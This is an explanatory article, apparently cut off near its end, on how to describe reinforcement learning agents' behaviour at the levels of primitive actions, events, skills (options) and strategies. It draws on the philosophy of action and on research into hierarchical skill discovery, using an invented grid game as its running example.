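# Levels of behaviour in reinforcement learning agents, from single actions to strategies

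## Reinforcement learning agents and the behaviour they produce

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn it a high total numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and self-driving cars. A program trained this way usually takes one very small action at a time, such as pressing a key or setting the voltage on a motor, then acts again a moment later. People watching it describe its behaviour in larger terms, saying that it explores, avoids enemies or defends a base. Researchers who study levels of behaviour try to work out how these descriptions differ, and when a larger one is true of the program and not merely convenient for the observer.

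### Observation, action and reward

The program that learns is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the formal problem, divides their interaction into time steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. Many tasks break naturally into separate runs called episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, after which the environment resets.

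An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Formally, a policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, describes one large family of methods that gradually shifts the weights in the direction that raises the agent's expected total reward.

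That total needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The usual choice is the discounted return. Counting from time step t, it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where r_t is the reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 makes late rewards count for less. Murphy gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps, but only 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 to one that takes 17, so training favours the quicker route. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward would count. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over a horizon of the order of 100 steps.

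The formula does not specify how the agent should earn its reward, and it is good practice to leave this out of the reward too. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, since a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. The agent learns how to achieve the designer's goal during training, so anyone who wants to know how it does so has to find out afterwards.

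### Partial views and hidden state

The textbook setting assumes that the state contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In many tasks the agent receives much less than that, a condition known as partial observability. One example is Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Its world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, but the agent sees only four cells to the left and right and three cells up and down. This view covers 63 cells, or about 1.5 per cent of the map.

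A partial view is a problem because different situations can look the same. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places, and the agent may need to act differently in each. A policy that responds only to the current image has to treat all of those places alike. Hafner notes that to survive for long in Crafter, an agent needs to remember where the lakes are, and to find rare materials, it needs to remember which parts of the map it has already searched.

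One remedy is to give the policy the last few observations instead of only the latest, but this does nothing for anything older. A more powerful remedy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from each time step to the next. That list is the network's hidden state, h. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the update as

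$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where o_t is the current observation and f is the recurrent part of the network. The policy then computes its action from h_t. Since h_{t−1} itself depended on the previous observation and on h_{t−2}, and so on back to the start, h_t can hold a trace of anything the agent has observed during the episode. In one common design, the gated recurrent unit, the network also computes at each step how much of the old hidden state to keep and how much to overwrite. Once training is over the weights stay fixed, and only the hidden state changes as the agent plays.

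In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with recurrent networks in ForageWorld, a survival game with cows, lakes and predators on a 96-by-96 grid. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that had no memory, the agents did much worse.

It is less clear how much of an agent's memory has to come from training. Wang and colleagues froze the recurrent part of their networks at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The resulting agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they did about as well as agents with fully trained networks. When researchers find a fact about the past in an agent's hidden state, it may therefore be there simply because recurrent networks tend to retain such facts, not because of training.

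### One primitive action at a time

The ForageWorld agents have a flat policy. The network maps the observation and the hidden state directly to a single primitive action from the environment's fixed list. Crafter's list has 17 actions, including four moves, "sleep", "do" (which acts on whatever is in front of the agent) and "noop" (which does nothing). At each step, a flat policy for Crafter gives a probability to each of the 17, and the program picks one. That action is the agent's entire output for the step, and no part of it stands for "look for water" or "get away from the zombie".

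A flat policy has no built-in layer that picks sub-tasks, so any description of the agent's behaviour above the level of single actions needs a justification. Hafner writes that a successful Crafter agent's behaviour "naturally decomposes into sub-tasks", and gives finding food and defending against monsters as examples of what the agent must do repeatedly. That may be right, but for an agent with a flat policy the decomposition is a hypothesis, because the agent's output doesn't show it directly.

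The lowest-level actions are whichever ones the designer makes available to the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows an action to be the voltage on a robot's motor or the decision to go to graduate school. If the designer of a survival game added "eat the nearest cow" to the list of available actions, it would be a primitive action for any agent in that game.

### Four descriptions of one episode

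An invented game illustrates the problem. It is a simplified relative of Crafter, which researchers still use to study what goes on inside agents, as in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026). The agent moves on a grid and has seven actions: up, down, left, right, interact, sleep and wait. It sees an area the same size as in Crafter. "Interact" acts on the neighbouring cell that the agent faces. The agent's food level is at most 9 and falls slowly. The agent receives a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise. Positions in the log give the distance to the right of the starting cell, then the distance above it.

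| Step | Position | In view | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | grass | right | agent moves |
| 1–11 | (1, 0) to (11, 0) | grass | right, eleven times | agent moves |
| 12 | (12, 0) | zombie at (16, 0) | up | agent moves |
| 13 | (12, 1) | zombie at (15, 0) | up | agent moves |
| 14 | (12, 2) | zombie at (14, 0) | up | agent moves |
| 15 | (12, 3) | zombie at (13, 0) | up | agent moves |
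| 16 | (12, 4) | cow at (12, 7) | up | agent moves |
| 17 | (12, 5) | cow at (12, 7) | up | agent moves |
| 18 | (12, 6) | cow at (12, 7) | interact | cow gone, food rises from 3 to 9, reward 1 |

Described as key presses, the episode is short: right twelve times, up six times, interact once.

A description in terms of events lists the changes these actions cause in the world. The agent's position changes eighteen times, and then the cow disappears and the food level rises. Crafter's software tallies 22 events of this sort, called "achievements", such as eating a cow, collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and gives the agent a reward the first time each one occurs in an episode.

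An observer looking for skills would divide the log into three stretches: crossing open ground in a straight line (steps 0 to 11), sidestepping a zombie (steps 12 to 15), and approaching and eating a cow (steps 16 to 18). A skill is a pattern of many primitive actions that starts, runs and ends as a unit and that the agent reuses. One episode can't show reuse, so the observer has to assume it. The key presses also don't mark the division at step 16, which falls within an unbroken run of "up".

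The last level is the strategy, a pattern in how an agent selects and adapts its actions or skills across situations. Here, the agent explores unseen ground until it finds food and avoids zombies on the way. An agent can follow the same strategy through many different action sequences. On a map with the cow to the left and no zombie, for example, only "interact" would remain of the key presses above.

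Of these four descriptions, the strategy leaves out the directions of travel but adds a claim that the log does not contain, about what the agent would do on other maps. Length has little to do with the difference in level, since the key presses take fewer words than the strategy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* poses a similar puzzle about driving, in which a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres or choices of where to go. Readers have to consider whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions or whether it is "a free choice".

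It is also unclear whether anyone can confirm the higher-level descriptions. Suppose a second agent searches for food by walking twelve steps in one direction and then turning, whatever is in view. (A recurrent network could do this, since its hidden state can keep count of the steps.) Each step right brings a column of seven new cells into view and each step up brings a row of nine, so turning at step 12 is a good way to continue the search. In this episode, the second agent produces exactly the same log as the agent above, even though only the first agent avoids zombies.

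Even "explores" is open to doubt. Murphy notes that recurrent policies typically do not plan actions to gather information, although some forms of training can produce this behaviour. Real agents raise similar difficulties. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, an article summarising the ForageWorld study, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) observe that an agent moving towards food could be planning its route, using memory to decide from moment to moment, or following a simple heuristic. These possibilities are very hard to tell apart from the agent's movements alone.

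In simple games, it is reasonable to look only at whether the agent earns its reward. An agent that scores well at Pong must be able to return the ball, as the ForageWorld summary points out, because there is only one way to score well. Survival games allow many strategies that are good enough, so agents with different strategies can earn the same reward. In the invented game, for example, both agents earn a return of 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83, from the start of the episode.

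Hafner's 2021 results include a real case of agents earning similar returns but behaving differently, though these were early agents that fell far short of human experts. He trained them with two learning algorithms, PPO and Rainbow. Late in training, the PPO agents earned an average return of 4.2 per episode and the Rainbow agents 5.0, with a spread of more than 1 on each figure. Over the whole of training, the Rainbow agents defeated a zombie in 39.6 per cent of episodes and the PPO agents in 2.0 per cent. The PPO agents made a wooden pickaxe in 21.1 per cent of episodes, against 4.8 per cent for Rainbow. These event counts show that the behaviour differed, but they do not identify the strategy behind either pattern. In the ForageWorld experiments of 2025, agents with similar final performance also differed greatly in how they moved and searched.

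The difference matters when the situation changes. Suppose that in the next episode a zombie appears in the agent's path at step 5. An agent that avoids zombies will turn aside then, but one that turns only after twelve steps will keep walking towards the zombie. Its designers could not have foreseen this from the first episode's reward data.

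## What makes one description of behaviour higher than another

The four descriptions of the cow episode seem to run from low to high, with key presses at the bottom and the strategy at the top, but "higher" can mean four things. A higher description may cover more time (duration), name a whole that includes what the lower one names (composition), name a result the agent brings about by doing what the lower one names (consequence), or name what the lower-level behaviour is for (purpose). These orderings often agree, so people use the single word "level" for all of them. When they disagree, "level" is ambiguous unless speakers specify which ordering they mean.

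### Four orderings of one log

The agent in the log presses "up", enters a new cell, eats a cow and stays fed.

Duration is the easiest ordering to measure, since it only requires counting time steps. Pressing "up", entering a cell and eating the cow (the "interact" at step 18) each take one step, while staying fed lasts as long as the agent lives. Duration therefore ranks staying fed above the other three but does not rank those three against each other.

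Composition is the relation of part to whole. The key presses at steps 16, 17 and 18 are parts of approaching and eating the cow, which is part of the episode. A part cannot last longer than its whole, so ranking behaviours by composition never contradicts ranking them by duration. But composition cannot rank two behaviours when neither is part of the other, even if one is longer. Crossing the open ground, which takes twelve steps, and approaching and eating the cow, which takes three, are such a pair.

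One description of behaviour can be higher than another because it names a consequence of the lower-level action. The agent enters the cell at (12, 1) by pressing "up", and it eats the cow by pressing "interact". This relation holds in only one direction, because the agent does not press "up" by entering the cell. The consequence also depends on the surroundings, since pressing "up" would not move the agent if it were facing a wall.

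The purpose of a behaviour is what the agent does it for. The same key presses and consequences in the log could come from an agent that avoids zombies or from one that merely turns after every twelve steps. In both cases, stepping up four times brings the cow into view, because the agent sees three cells upwards. The zombie-avoiding agent sidesteps to avoid the zombie, and finding the cow is only a consequence, whereas the step-counting agent turns to find food.

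### Doing one thing by doing another

Philosophers of action have studied the word "by" closely. In the 1960s Arthur Danto drew attention to what he called basic actions, which a person does, but not by doing something else. Someone may move a stone by pushing against it, but people do not ordinarily move an arm by doing something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the main argument for basic actions is that without them there would be an infinite regress, because a person would always have to do something else first and could never begin to act.

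Michael Thompson has challenged this argument. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone from one place to another also pushes it to the halfway point, and to the point halfway to that, and so on. There always seems to be a smaller action by which the person does the larger one. For a game-playing agent the division does stop, because the agent cannot make half a press of "up". But where it stops depends only on the time step and list of actions the designer chose.

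A primitive action may not be the smallest thing the agent has learned to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baseball pitcher, who throws by moving a hand but may be unable to move it in just that way except when throwing. The movement is more basic than the throw as a means, but the throw may itself be basic in terms of know-how. Similarly, a trained agent could output single key presses but have learned some sequence of them only as a whole.

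Donald Davidson argued that people perform fewer actions than it seems. If someone alerts a burglar by turning on a light, and turns on the light by flipping a switch, Davidson counts one action with three descriptions. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". In his example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, there is nothing left for her to do, even though the king is still alive. On this view the killing took no longer than the hand movement, so a description can be higher because it includes later consequences, even if the action it describes is no longer. Similarly, an agent in Crafter can plant a sapling in one step and so provide itself with food much later.

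Alvin Goldman disagreed with Davidson. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) he held that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two distinct acts, and that the flipping "level-generates" the turning on. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of course notes, lays out his objections, which rest on the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose John kills Smith by pulling a trigger. Pulling the trigger made the gun go off, but it sounds false that killing Smith made the gun go off. The killing also seems to last longer than the pull if Smith takes time to die. Finally, John killed Smith by pulling the trigger but did not pull the trigger by killing Smith, which is hard to explain if the two are the same act.

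Davidson's defenders can reply that some of these sentences are odd but true. The killing consisted in pulling the trigger, so the killing did make the gun go off. They can add that Goldman's view produces too many acts. On that view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs three acts: pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling. The one-way direction of "by" is Goldman's best argument, but Davidson can account for it by treating "by" as an ordering of descriptions.

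Davidson and Goldman would both place eating the cow above pressing "interact", so researchers can rank the entries in a log without settling the dispute over how many things the agent did at step 18. The dispute matters when researchers count behaviour. Someone who adds up key presses, cows eaten and rises in food level as separate pieces of behaviour has counted one press three times.

Goldman's account is also useful for its list of ways in which one act can generate another. Baier (1972), in *Ways and Means*, rejected his analysis of basic actions but still called level-generation a useful concept. The course notes describe four kinds:

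- In causal generation, an act has an effect that earns it a new description. Flipping the switch makes the light go on, so the person has turned on the light. Entering a cell by pressing "up" is a case of this.
- In conventional generation, a rule makes one act count as another, as when moving a chess piece counts as checkmate.
- In simple generation, some other fact does this work. John outjumps Jim by jumping 18 feet, given that Jim jumped only 15. An agent might break a survival record in the same way, and its own log would not show it.
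- In augmentation generation, the new description only adds detail, as when someone who goes for a run also goes for a run at a certain speed.

Augmentation probably does not raise the level at all. "Pressing 'up' with a zombie four cells away" is more specific than "pressing 'up'", but the agent does not do one by doing the other. *Actions and Events* (1975) takes a middle position, in which only causal generation produces distinct actions. That position is awkward to apply to video games, where a single program may compute both the effects of a key press and the points the rules award for it.

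### Picking up an item

Whether moving and picking things up belong on the same level depends on the game. In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers have used to test agents, picking up an item has its own key, just as moving does. But when NetHack's autopickup setting is on, the character can collect items by walking onto them, so picking up an item is a consequence of moving. The same is true in Capture the Flag, a team game in which DeepMind trained agents in a simulated 3D world. An agent takes the opposing team's flag by touching it, and there is no separate "pick up" action. In Crafter, the agent collects wood with the same "do" action that it uses to attack a zombie.

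"Pick up" is confusing partly because it can name either a command or its result. Pressing NetHack's pick-up key on empty floor is still a primitive action, but nothing enters the inventory. It is clearer to treat the key press as the primitive action and getting the item as an event in every game. The event then always has the same place in the ordering, although the number of steps between it and the primitive action varies. In Capture the Flag, the agent takes the flag by reaching it and reaches it by pressing "forward".

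How an agent picks up items affects what an observer can infer from a pickup. An agent that presses a dedicated key has at least made a separate choice at that moment. If items are collected by touch, the agent may have run over one on its way to somewhere else. To tell whether it did, an observer would need to know if the agent changes course when the item is in a different place.

### What an action is for

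Purpose is the hardest of the four orderings to apply to a program. Elizabeth Anscombe approached it through a series of questions to a man working the handle of a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arms, he could answer that he is operating the pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he could say that he is sending water to a house. If we ask why again, he could say that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a higher description of his action, and he understands what he is doing under each description. If his movements also frighten a squirrel, that is a consequence, but it does not belong in the series.

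A flat policy only outputs key presses, so nobody can ask it these questions. People's reasons for acting are not always clear either, and philosophers have proposed ways to identify them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both at the barber's. He goes for the haircut. Davidson argued that this can only mean that his wish for a haircut, not for soda, caused him to go. Some philosophers who reject causal accounts look instead at what the person would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted bad, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health.

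The turn at step 12 of the log is a similar case because it both takes the agent out of the zombie's path and brings new ground into view. To apply Davidson's answer, we would look inside the network for what caused the turn. To apply the answer about Mary, we would run the game again without the zombie. If the agent still turned at step 12, it was probably not turning to avoid the zombie in the original game.

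Either method uses "purpose" in a weak sense. Davidson tied action to intention and belief, and he held that animals have no beliefs. By his standard, a game-playing agent would probably not be acting. Other philosophers require less. Fred Dretske, for example, required only a capacity to represent the world, which he understood roughly as a response learned through experience of the environment. A trained agent might meet this condition. "The agent turned in order to avoid the zombie" can then describe what the agent's choice depends on, without implying that it feels fear or has a plan.

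Purpose also differs from consequence in its timing, because an agent can act for a purpose before achieving it, even if it never does. A person can be crossing the street and never get across. Similarly, an agent at step 17 may be approaching a cow to eat it, even if the episode ends before step 18 and the agent never eats it.

### Where the orderings disagree

Suppose an agent stands beside a gap in a wall and presses "wait" forty times, until a cow comes through and the agent eats it. For those forty steps, the agent repeats one primitive action and causes no visible change. Only its purpose makes this an ambush, because an idle agent, or one whose training has left it stuck on a single key, could produce the same forty actions. Similarly, someone who pauses to cook a snack can still be writing a letter, as long as the letter guides what they do overall. An agent is lying in wait if it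 chose a place where cows pass and would stop waiting when one arrived.

Checkmate is delivered by a single move that can't be divided into smaller moves, yet it wins the game. That move is not itself a strategy, although people might well call it strategic. A program that picks legal moves at random will occasionally deliver checkmate. To credit a player with a strategy, an observer needs to know how the player would have chosen in other positions.

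The length of a behaviour is weak evidence that it is strategic. An agent may press "right" for forty steps to move down a corridor, but if its only alternative is to turn back, it has almost nothing to select or adapt to. Entering the corridor may have been a strategic choice, but the remaining thirty-nine steps add little evidence of one.

Avoidance is difficult because it depends on something that does not happen. The agent in the log did not touch the zombie, but it also did not do countless other things, and an observer learns nothing from most of them. Philosophers meet the same difficulty with omissions. In one example from the encyclopedia, Larry protests against his university's budget cuts by skipping the department's holiday party. He can do this by going to a bar or sleeping through the evening, so no particular bodily movement makes up the protest.

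An agent's avoidance likewise has no fixed set of key presses, and the log doesn't record it as an event. It prevents a contact that would otherwise have occurred. If the agent had kept pressing "right" from step 12 and the zombie had kept coming, they would have met near (14, 0) two steps later. This comparison shows only that the turn kept the agent safe, which is equally true of the step-counting agent. A test for avoidance also has to show that the zombie's presence changes what the agent does.

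### Ladders from animal behaviour and robot football

Researchers have long arranged animal behaviour in levels. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Niko Tinbergen placed the reproductive instinct of the male stickleback above fighting, nest-building and mating. He put acts such as chasing and biting below fighting, and the movements of fins and muscles below those acts. His hierarchy combined purpose with composition, and he proposed that higher centres in the nervous system activate lower ones. In a 1976 essay on hierarchical organisation, Richard Dawkins treated hierarchy as a relation among decisions, in which a general decision, such as to groom, narrows the choices that follow.

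In *Toward a Science of Computational Ethology* (2014), David Anderson and Pietro Perona order behaviour mainly by composition. The smallest units are "movemes", such as a single step or turn. Movemes combine in a regular order into "actions", such as walking, and actions combine more loosely into "activities", such as courtship. Their "action" is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call a skill, and well above a primitive action.

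Ranking behaviours by composition, with higher ones made up of lower ones, requires agreement on where each part begins and ends. The encyclopedia uses the example of making an omelette, which runs from checking the ingredients through buying milk to breaking the eggs. Some philosophers argue that the breaks between such phases are largely arbitrary, at least as far as the activity itself is concerned, while others defend a real difference between intending to do something and doing it. The observer's division of the log at step 16 may be arbitrary in the same way.

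Prokopenko, Butler and Howard (2001), in *On Emergence of Scalable Tactical and Strategic Behaviour*, proposed a ladder for programs that play simulated robot football. They called their framework Deep Behaviour Projection, and it ranks agents by what their choices depend on:

- A Clockwork agent sends fixed commands at fixed times.
- A Tropistic agent responds directly to what it senses, like a goalkeeper that tries to catch any ball that comes close.
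- A Hysteretic agent also keeps an internal state.
- A Task-Oriented agent selects a task, which enables some of its rules for behaviour and disables the rest.
- A Process-Oriented agent selects among sets of related tasks, so that its behaviour can stay coherent for longer.

If S is the set of things an agent can sense, I the set of its internal states and E the set of its outputs, the definition of a Hysteretic agent is

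$$\text{behaviour}: I \times S \to E, \qquad \text{update}: I \times S \to I$$

The internal state and the current observation together determine both the output and the next internal state. A recurrent network with a flat policy has essentially this form, with the hidden state as I, although it may sample its action from the probabilities it computes. Every such agent therefore counts as Hysteretic, whether it wanders aimlessly or defends a base. The ladder sorts agents by their design, which need not match the level of their behaviour.

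Prokopenko and colleagues observed that elaborate Hysteretic behaviour can achieve the same results as any given task, but that the task captures the pattern more concisely. In one example, a defender chases the ball while a teammate runs to a point between the attacker and the goal. This looks like a planned manoeuvre, but it arose among Hysteretic players because a player stopped chasing when its internal state recorded that a teammate was already pressing the attacker. The paper draws on observations of its own team and reports no measurements, so it illustrates how the levels relate but does not test the relationship.

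### A working ladder

The four descriptions of the cow episode can still form a ladder, provided that each step up it has its own stated ordering.

| Rung | Example from the log | What separates it from the rung below |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive action | Pressing "interact" at step 18 | Nothing lies below it, because the designer fixed the list of actions |
| Event | The cow disappears and the food level rises | Consequence: the agent brings the event about by pressing a key |
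| Skill | Approaching and eating a cow, steps 16 to 18 | Composition: several key presses, with the events they cause, form one reusable unit |
| Strategy | Exploring until food appears and keeping away from zombies | Purpose: the agent selects and adapts its actions or skills for the sake of something, across situations |

The table does not include duration. A skill takes longer than any one of its key presses, but this follows from composition. Strategies also differ from skills in more than length. A skill starts, runs and ends, and in its formal version, called an option, the designer or the learning algorithm specifies all three. A strategy may apply throughout an episode but be visible only at the few moments when the agent has a real choice.

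An agent does not need to use every level. The agent waiting by the wall follows a strategy that selects the same primitive action for forty steps, without using a skill or producing an event to record. Higher levels also require a different kind of evidence. A complete log of one episode is enough to establish which keys the agent pressed and which events followed, but not whether the agent has a skill or a strategy.

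## Skills as units made of many actions

A researcher who wants to show that an agent has a skill first needs an exact definition of one. The usual choice is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced as a generalisation of the primitive action. An option has three parts:

- The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
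- The internal policy, π, gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option is running.
- The termination condition, β, gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent reaches.

In an option for opening a door, the initiation set I would contain the states in which there is a door. The agent would follow the policy π to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination probability β would be 1 once the door was open. When an option stops, the agent can select another. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

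### "Go to the cow" as an option

In the invented game, "go to the cow" could have these parts:

- I contains every state in which a cow is in view and the agent is not yet facing one in the next cell.
- Under π, the agent presses the key that brings it closer to the nearest cow.
- β is 1 if the agent faces a cow in the next cell or if no cow is in view, and 0 otherwise.

In the log, the option could start at step 16, when the cow comes into view at (12, 7). The agent presses "up" twice and the option stops at (12, 6), where the agent uses "interact" to eat the cow. Sutton and colleagues note that two options taken in sequence make a new option. "Go to the cow" followed by "interact" is therefore also an option, covering steps 16 to 18.

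A macro is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the state, such as "up, up, interact". It would have worked equally well in this episode, but it would have missed the cow if the cow had moved one cell to the left. An agent following the option would have changed direction.

The termination condition above also does not depend on most of the state, including the agent's position and its food level. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that most methods for discovering options instead define an option's goal as recreating an entire earlier state. An agent would then need a separate option for each cell in which it might meet a cow. Their method finds moments when the agent sees something unusually novel, identifies the few features that made it novel, and defines the goal by those features alone. In three games with image input, agents trained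 this way did better than flat agents and agents whose options aimed at whole images.

### Decisions of different lengths

In a Markov decision process, the textbook setting, the state contains everything relevant about the past and the agent makes a decision at every step. An agent that chooses among options decides at irregular intervals. If it chooses "go to the cow" at step 16, it chooses again at step 18, and it would choose later if the cow were farther away.

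A semi-Markov decision process allows for these gaps. The starting state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of where the option will stop, how many steps it will take and how much reward the agent will collect. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the environment is a Markov decision process, choosing among any fixed set of options, each run until it stops, is a semi-Markov decision process. This is true because once an option has started, the actions depend only on π, the stopping point only on β, and the new states only on the environment, so nothing that happened before the start makes a difference.

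If an option o starts in state s_t and runs for k steps, its value is

$$Q(s_t, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\right]$$

where V is the expected return from the state in which the option stops, and the average is over everything that could happen, including different values of k. Going to the cow takes two steps and earns nothing, after which "interact" earns 1. Starting the option at step 16 is therefore worth 0.99², or 0.98, if the episode ends with the meal.

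The process is only semi-Markov because, between decisions, the state alone doesn't predict the next key press. At (12, 5), an agent going to the cow presses "up", but an agent in the middle of an option for crossing open ground might press "right". An option may also depend on what has happened since it started. For example, "walk twelve steps and then turn" depends on how many steps the agent has taken.

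### Built-in and attributed options

Some agents are built with options. A controller selects an option, and the option's internal policy then produces the key presses until the option terminates. Researchers can read the controller's output to see which option is running. A flat policy has no such output, so saying that a flat agent has the option "go to the cow" means proposing an initiation set I, an internal policy π and a termination condition β that fit its behaviour.

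Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has a controller that chooses options. Sutton and colleagues point out that every policy for choosing options determines a flat policy that selects the same primitive actions. The flat policy usually needs some memory, because the right action depends on which option would have been running, but a recurrent network has that memory in its hidden state.

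High reward does not prove that an agent has built-in options. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) notes that primitive actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy, and that a fixed set of options can even rule out the best policy. It gives the example of a robot whose door-opening skill fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle.

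Attributing an option to an agent still leads to predictions that could turn out false. If "go to the cow" is the right description, the agent should approach cows in places where nobody has yet watched it, and stop under the conditions in β. Whether the agent sticks with an approach once it has started is a less reliable sign of an option. An agent with a built-in option that ignores zombies will keep walking towards the cow when a zombie appears beside it, whereas a flat agent may turn away at any step. But Sutton and colleagues also describe agents that interrupt an option when a better one becomes available, and these could turn away just as quickly.

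### Too many ways to cut a trajectory

The harder problem with attributed options is that many different sets of them fit the same behaviour. The log of the cow episode contains 19 actions with 18 gaps between them, and an observer could either place a boundary or not in each gap. That gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide the episode, ranging from a separate option for every key press to one option for the whole episode.

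*Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in programs that learn skills from recorded play. These programs had typically looked for the skills that made the recorded actions most probable. Skills that last one step and skills that cover a whole episode both reproduce the recording perfectly, so both get the best possible score. Neither is much use for a new task, because one-step skills just return the original list of actions and whole-episode skills can only repeat an old solution.

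Choosing between divisions therefore requires another criterion, and researchers have not agreed on one. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what good structure is, and they organise the field by the benefits options might have. Options may help an agent explore, plan more easily, work out which earlier decisions led to a reward, or transfer what it has learned to a new situation. They may also help people interpret what the agent does. An option that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

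### Doorways and communities

Some criteria for choosing options use a graph of the environment, with a node for each state and a link for each possible transition. A bottleneck is a state that connects otherwise well-separated regions of the graph, like a doorway between two rooms. Researchers have defined bottlenecks in several ways, for example as states that lie on the shortest path between many pairs of other states. Each bottleneck can then serve as the goal of an option.

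Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that such options can speed up planning. They gave a planning program a grid of four rooms and calculated the value of each cell in repeated rounds, starting from the goal. With primitive actions alone, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per round. With options for walking to each doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. The options suited this test because the goal was a doorway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the program needed the primitive actions as well.

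Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the regions instead of the doorways. They divide the graph into clusters, often called communities, with many links inside them and few between them. The score for a division into k clusters is its modularity,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( e_{ii} - \rho\, a_i^2 \right)$$

where e_ii is the share of all links that lie inside cluster i, a_i is the share with at least one end in cluster i, and ρ is a setting that controls how fine the division is. An algorithm called Louvain searches for a high-scoring division, treats each cluster as a single node, and repeats the search on the smaller graph until the score stops improving. Each round produces a level of larger clusters. The skills at that level take the agent from one cluster to its neighbour, and they do so by calling skills from the level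 below.

The levels often match what a person would expect. Evans and Şimşek applied the method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three poles without placing one on a smaller disc. The method found three levels of skills. Those at the top level move the largest disc, those in the middle the second-largest, and those at the bottom the third-largest. In a grid of rooms, each room formed its own cluster at the third of four levels.

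In five of the six environments, agents with these skills learned much faster than agents with only primitive actions, and faster than agents with skills from other methods. In the sixth, the Towers of Hanoi, no set of skills helped much, so a hierarchy can look exactly right to a person and still do little for learning.

The number of levels depends partly on settings such as ρ. In the Towers of Hanoi, the method found one level at ρ = 10, and a second appeared when ρ fell to 3.3. Existing levels generally stayed the same when a new one appeared. The experiments used ρ = 0.05 and excluded any level whose clusters averaged fewer than four states.

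These criteria could still yield skills in the cow game, even though open grass has no doorways, because a state includes more than the agent's position. Evans and Şimşek also tested a game in which a taxi collects a passenger and cannot return to the state in which the passenger was waiting. The top-level skills in that game were driving to the passenger and picking them up. Eating a cow is also irreversible, so the method would probably separate the states before the cow is eaten from those after and produce a skill for going to the cow and eating it.

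### Usefulness for planning

Doorways are useful subgoals only if the agent has reasons to go through them. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best hierarchy for a set of tasks as the one that minimises the geometric mean number of trial-and-error attempts an agent needs to solve a task or subtask from the set. In a grid of rooms, when the tasks were to find the shortest path between every pair of cells, the best hierarchy divided the grid at the doorways. In simulations, agents given subtasks for reaching doorways learned a route faster than agents without subtasks, while agents given subtasks for walking into corners learned it more slowly.

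It sometimes also singled out one cell near the middle of a room. Where several paths were equally short, Solway and colleagues had to pick one, and their picks occasionally sent many routes through the same cell. They considered this a nuisance and chose paths to prevent it. But such a cell could be informative to someone studying a particular agent, because it would reflect the agent's habits rather than the layout of the rooms.

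Solway and colleagues also had forty people learn which locations in a small town were next to each other, without seeing a map, and then choose a site for a bus stop. The participants chose one of the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others, after a correction for chance. If people notice bottlenecks this readily, an observer who divides an agent's behaviour by eye may be marking bottlenecks in the environment, whether or not they matter to the agent.

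### The shortest description

Solway and colleagues proved that their best hierarchy also gives the shortest code for the solutions to the tasks. Short description can also be the criterion by itself, which is called minimum description length. *SkillZip* (2026), which applies the idea to written instructions for language-model agents, explains that a shared unit is worth having when defining it once and referring to it takes less space than repeating it.

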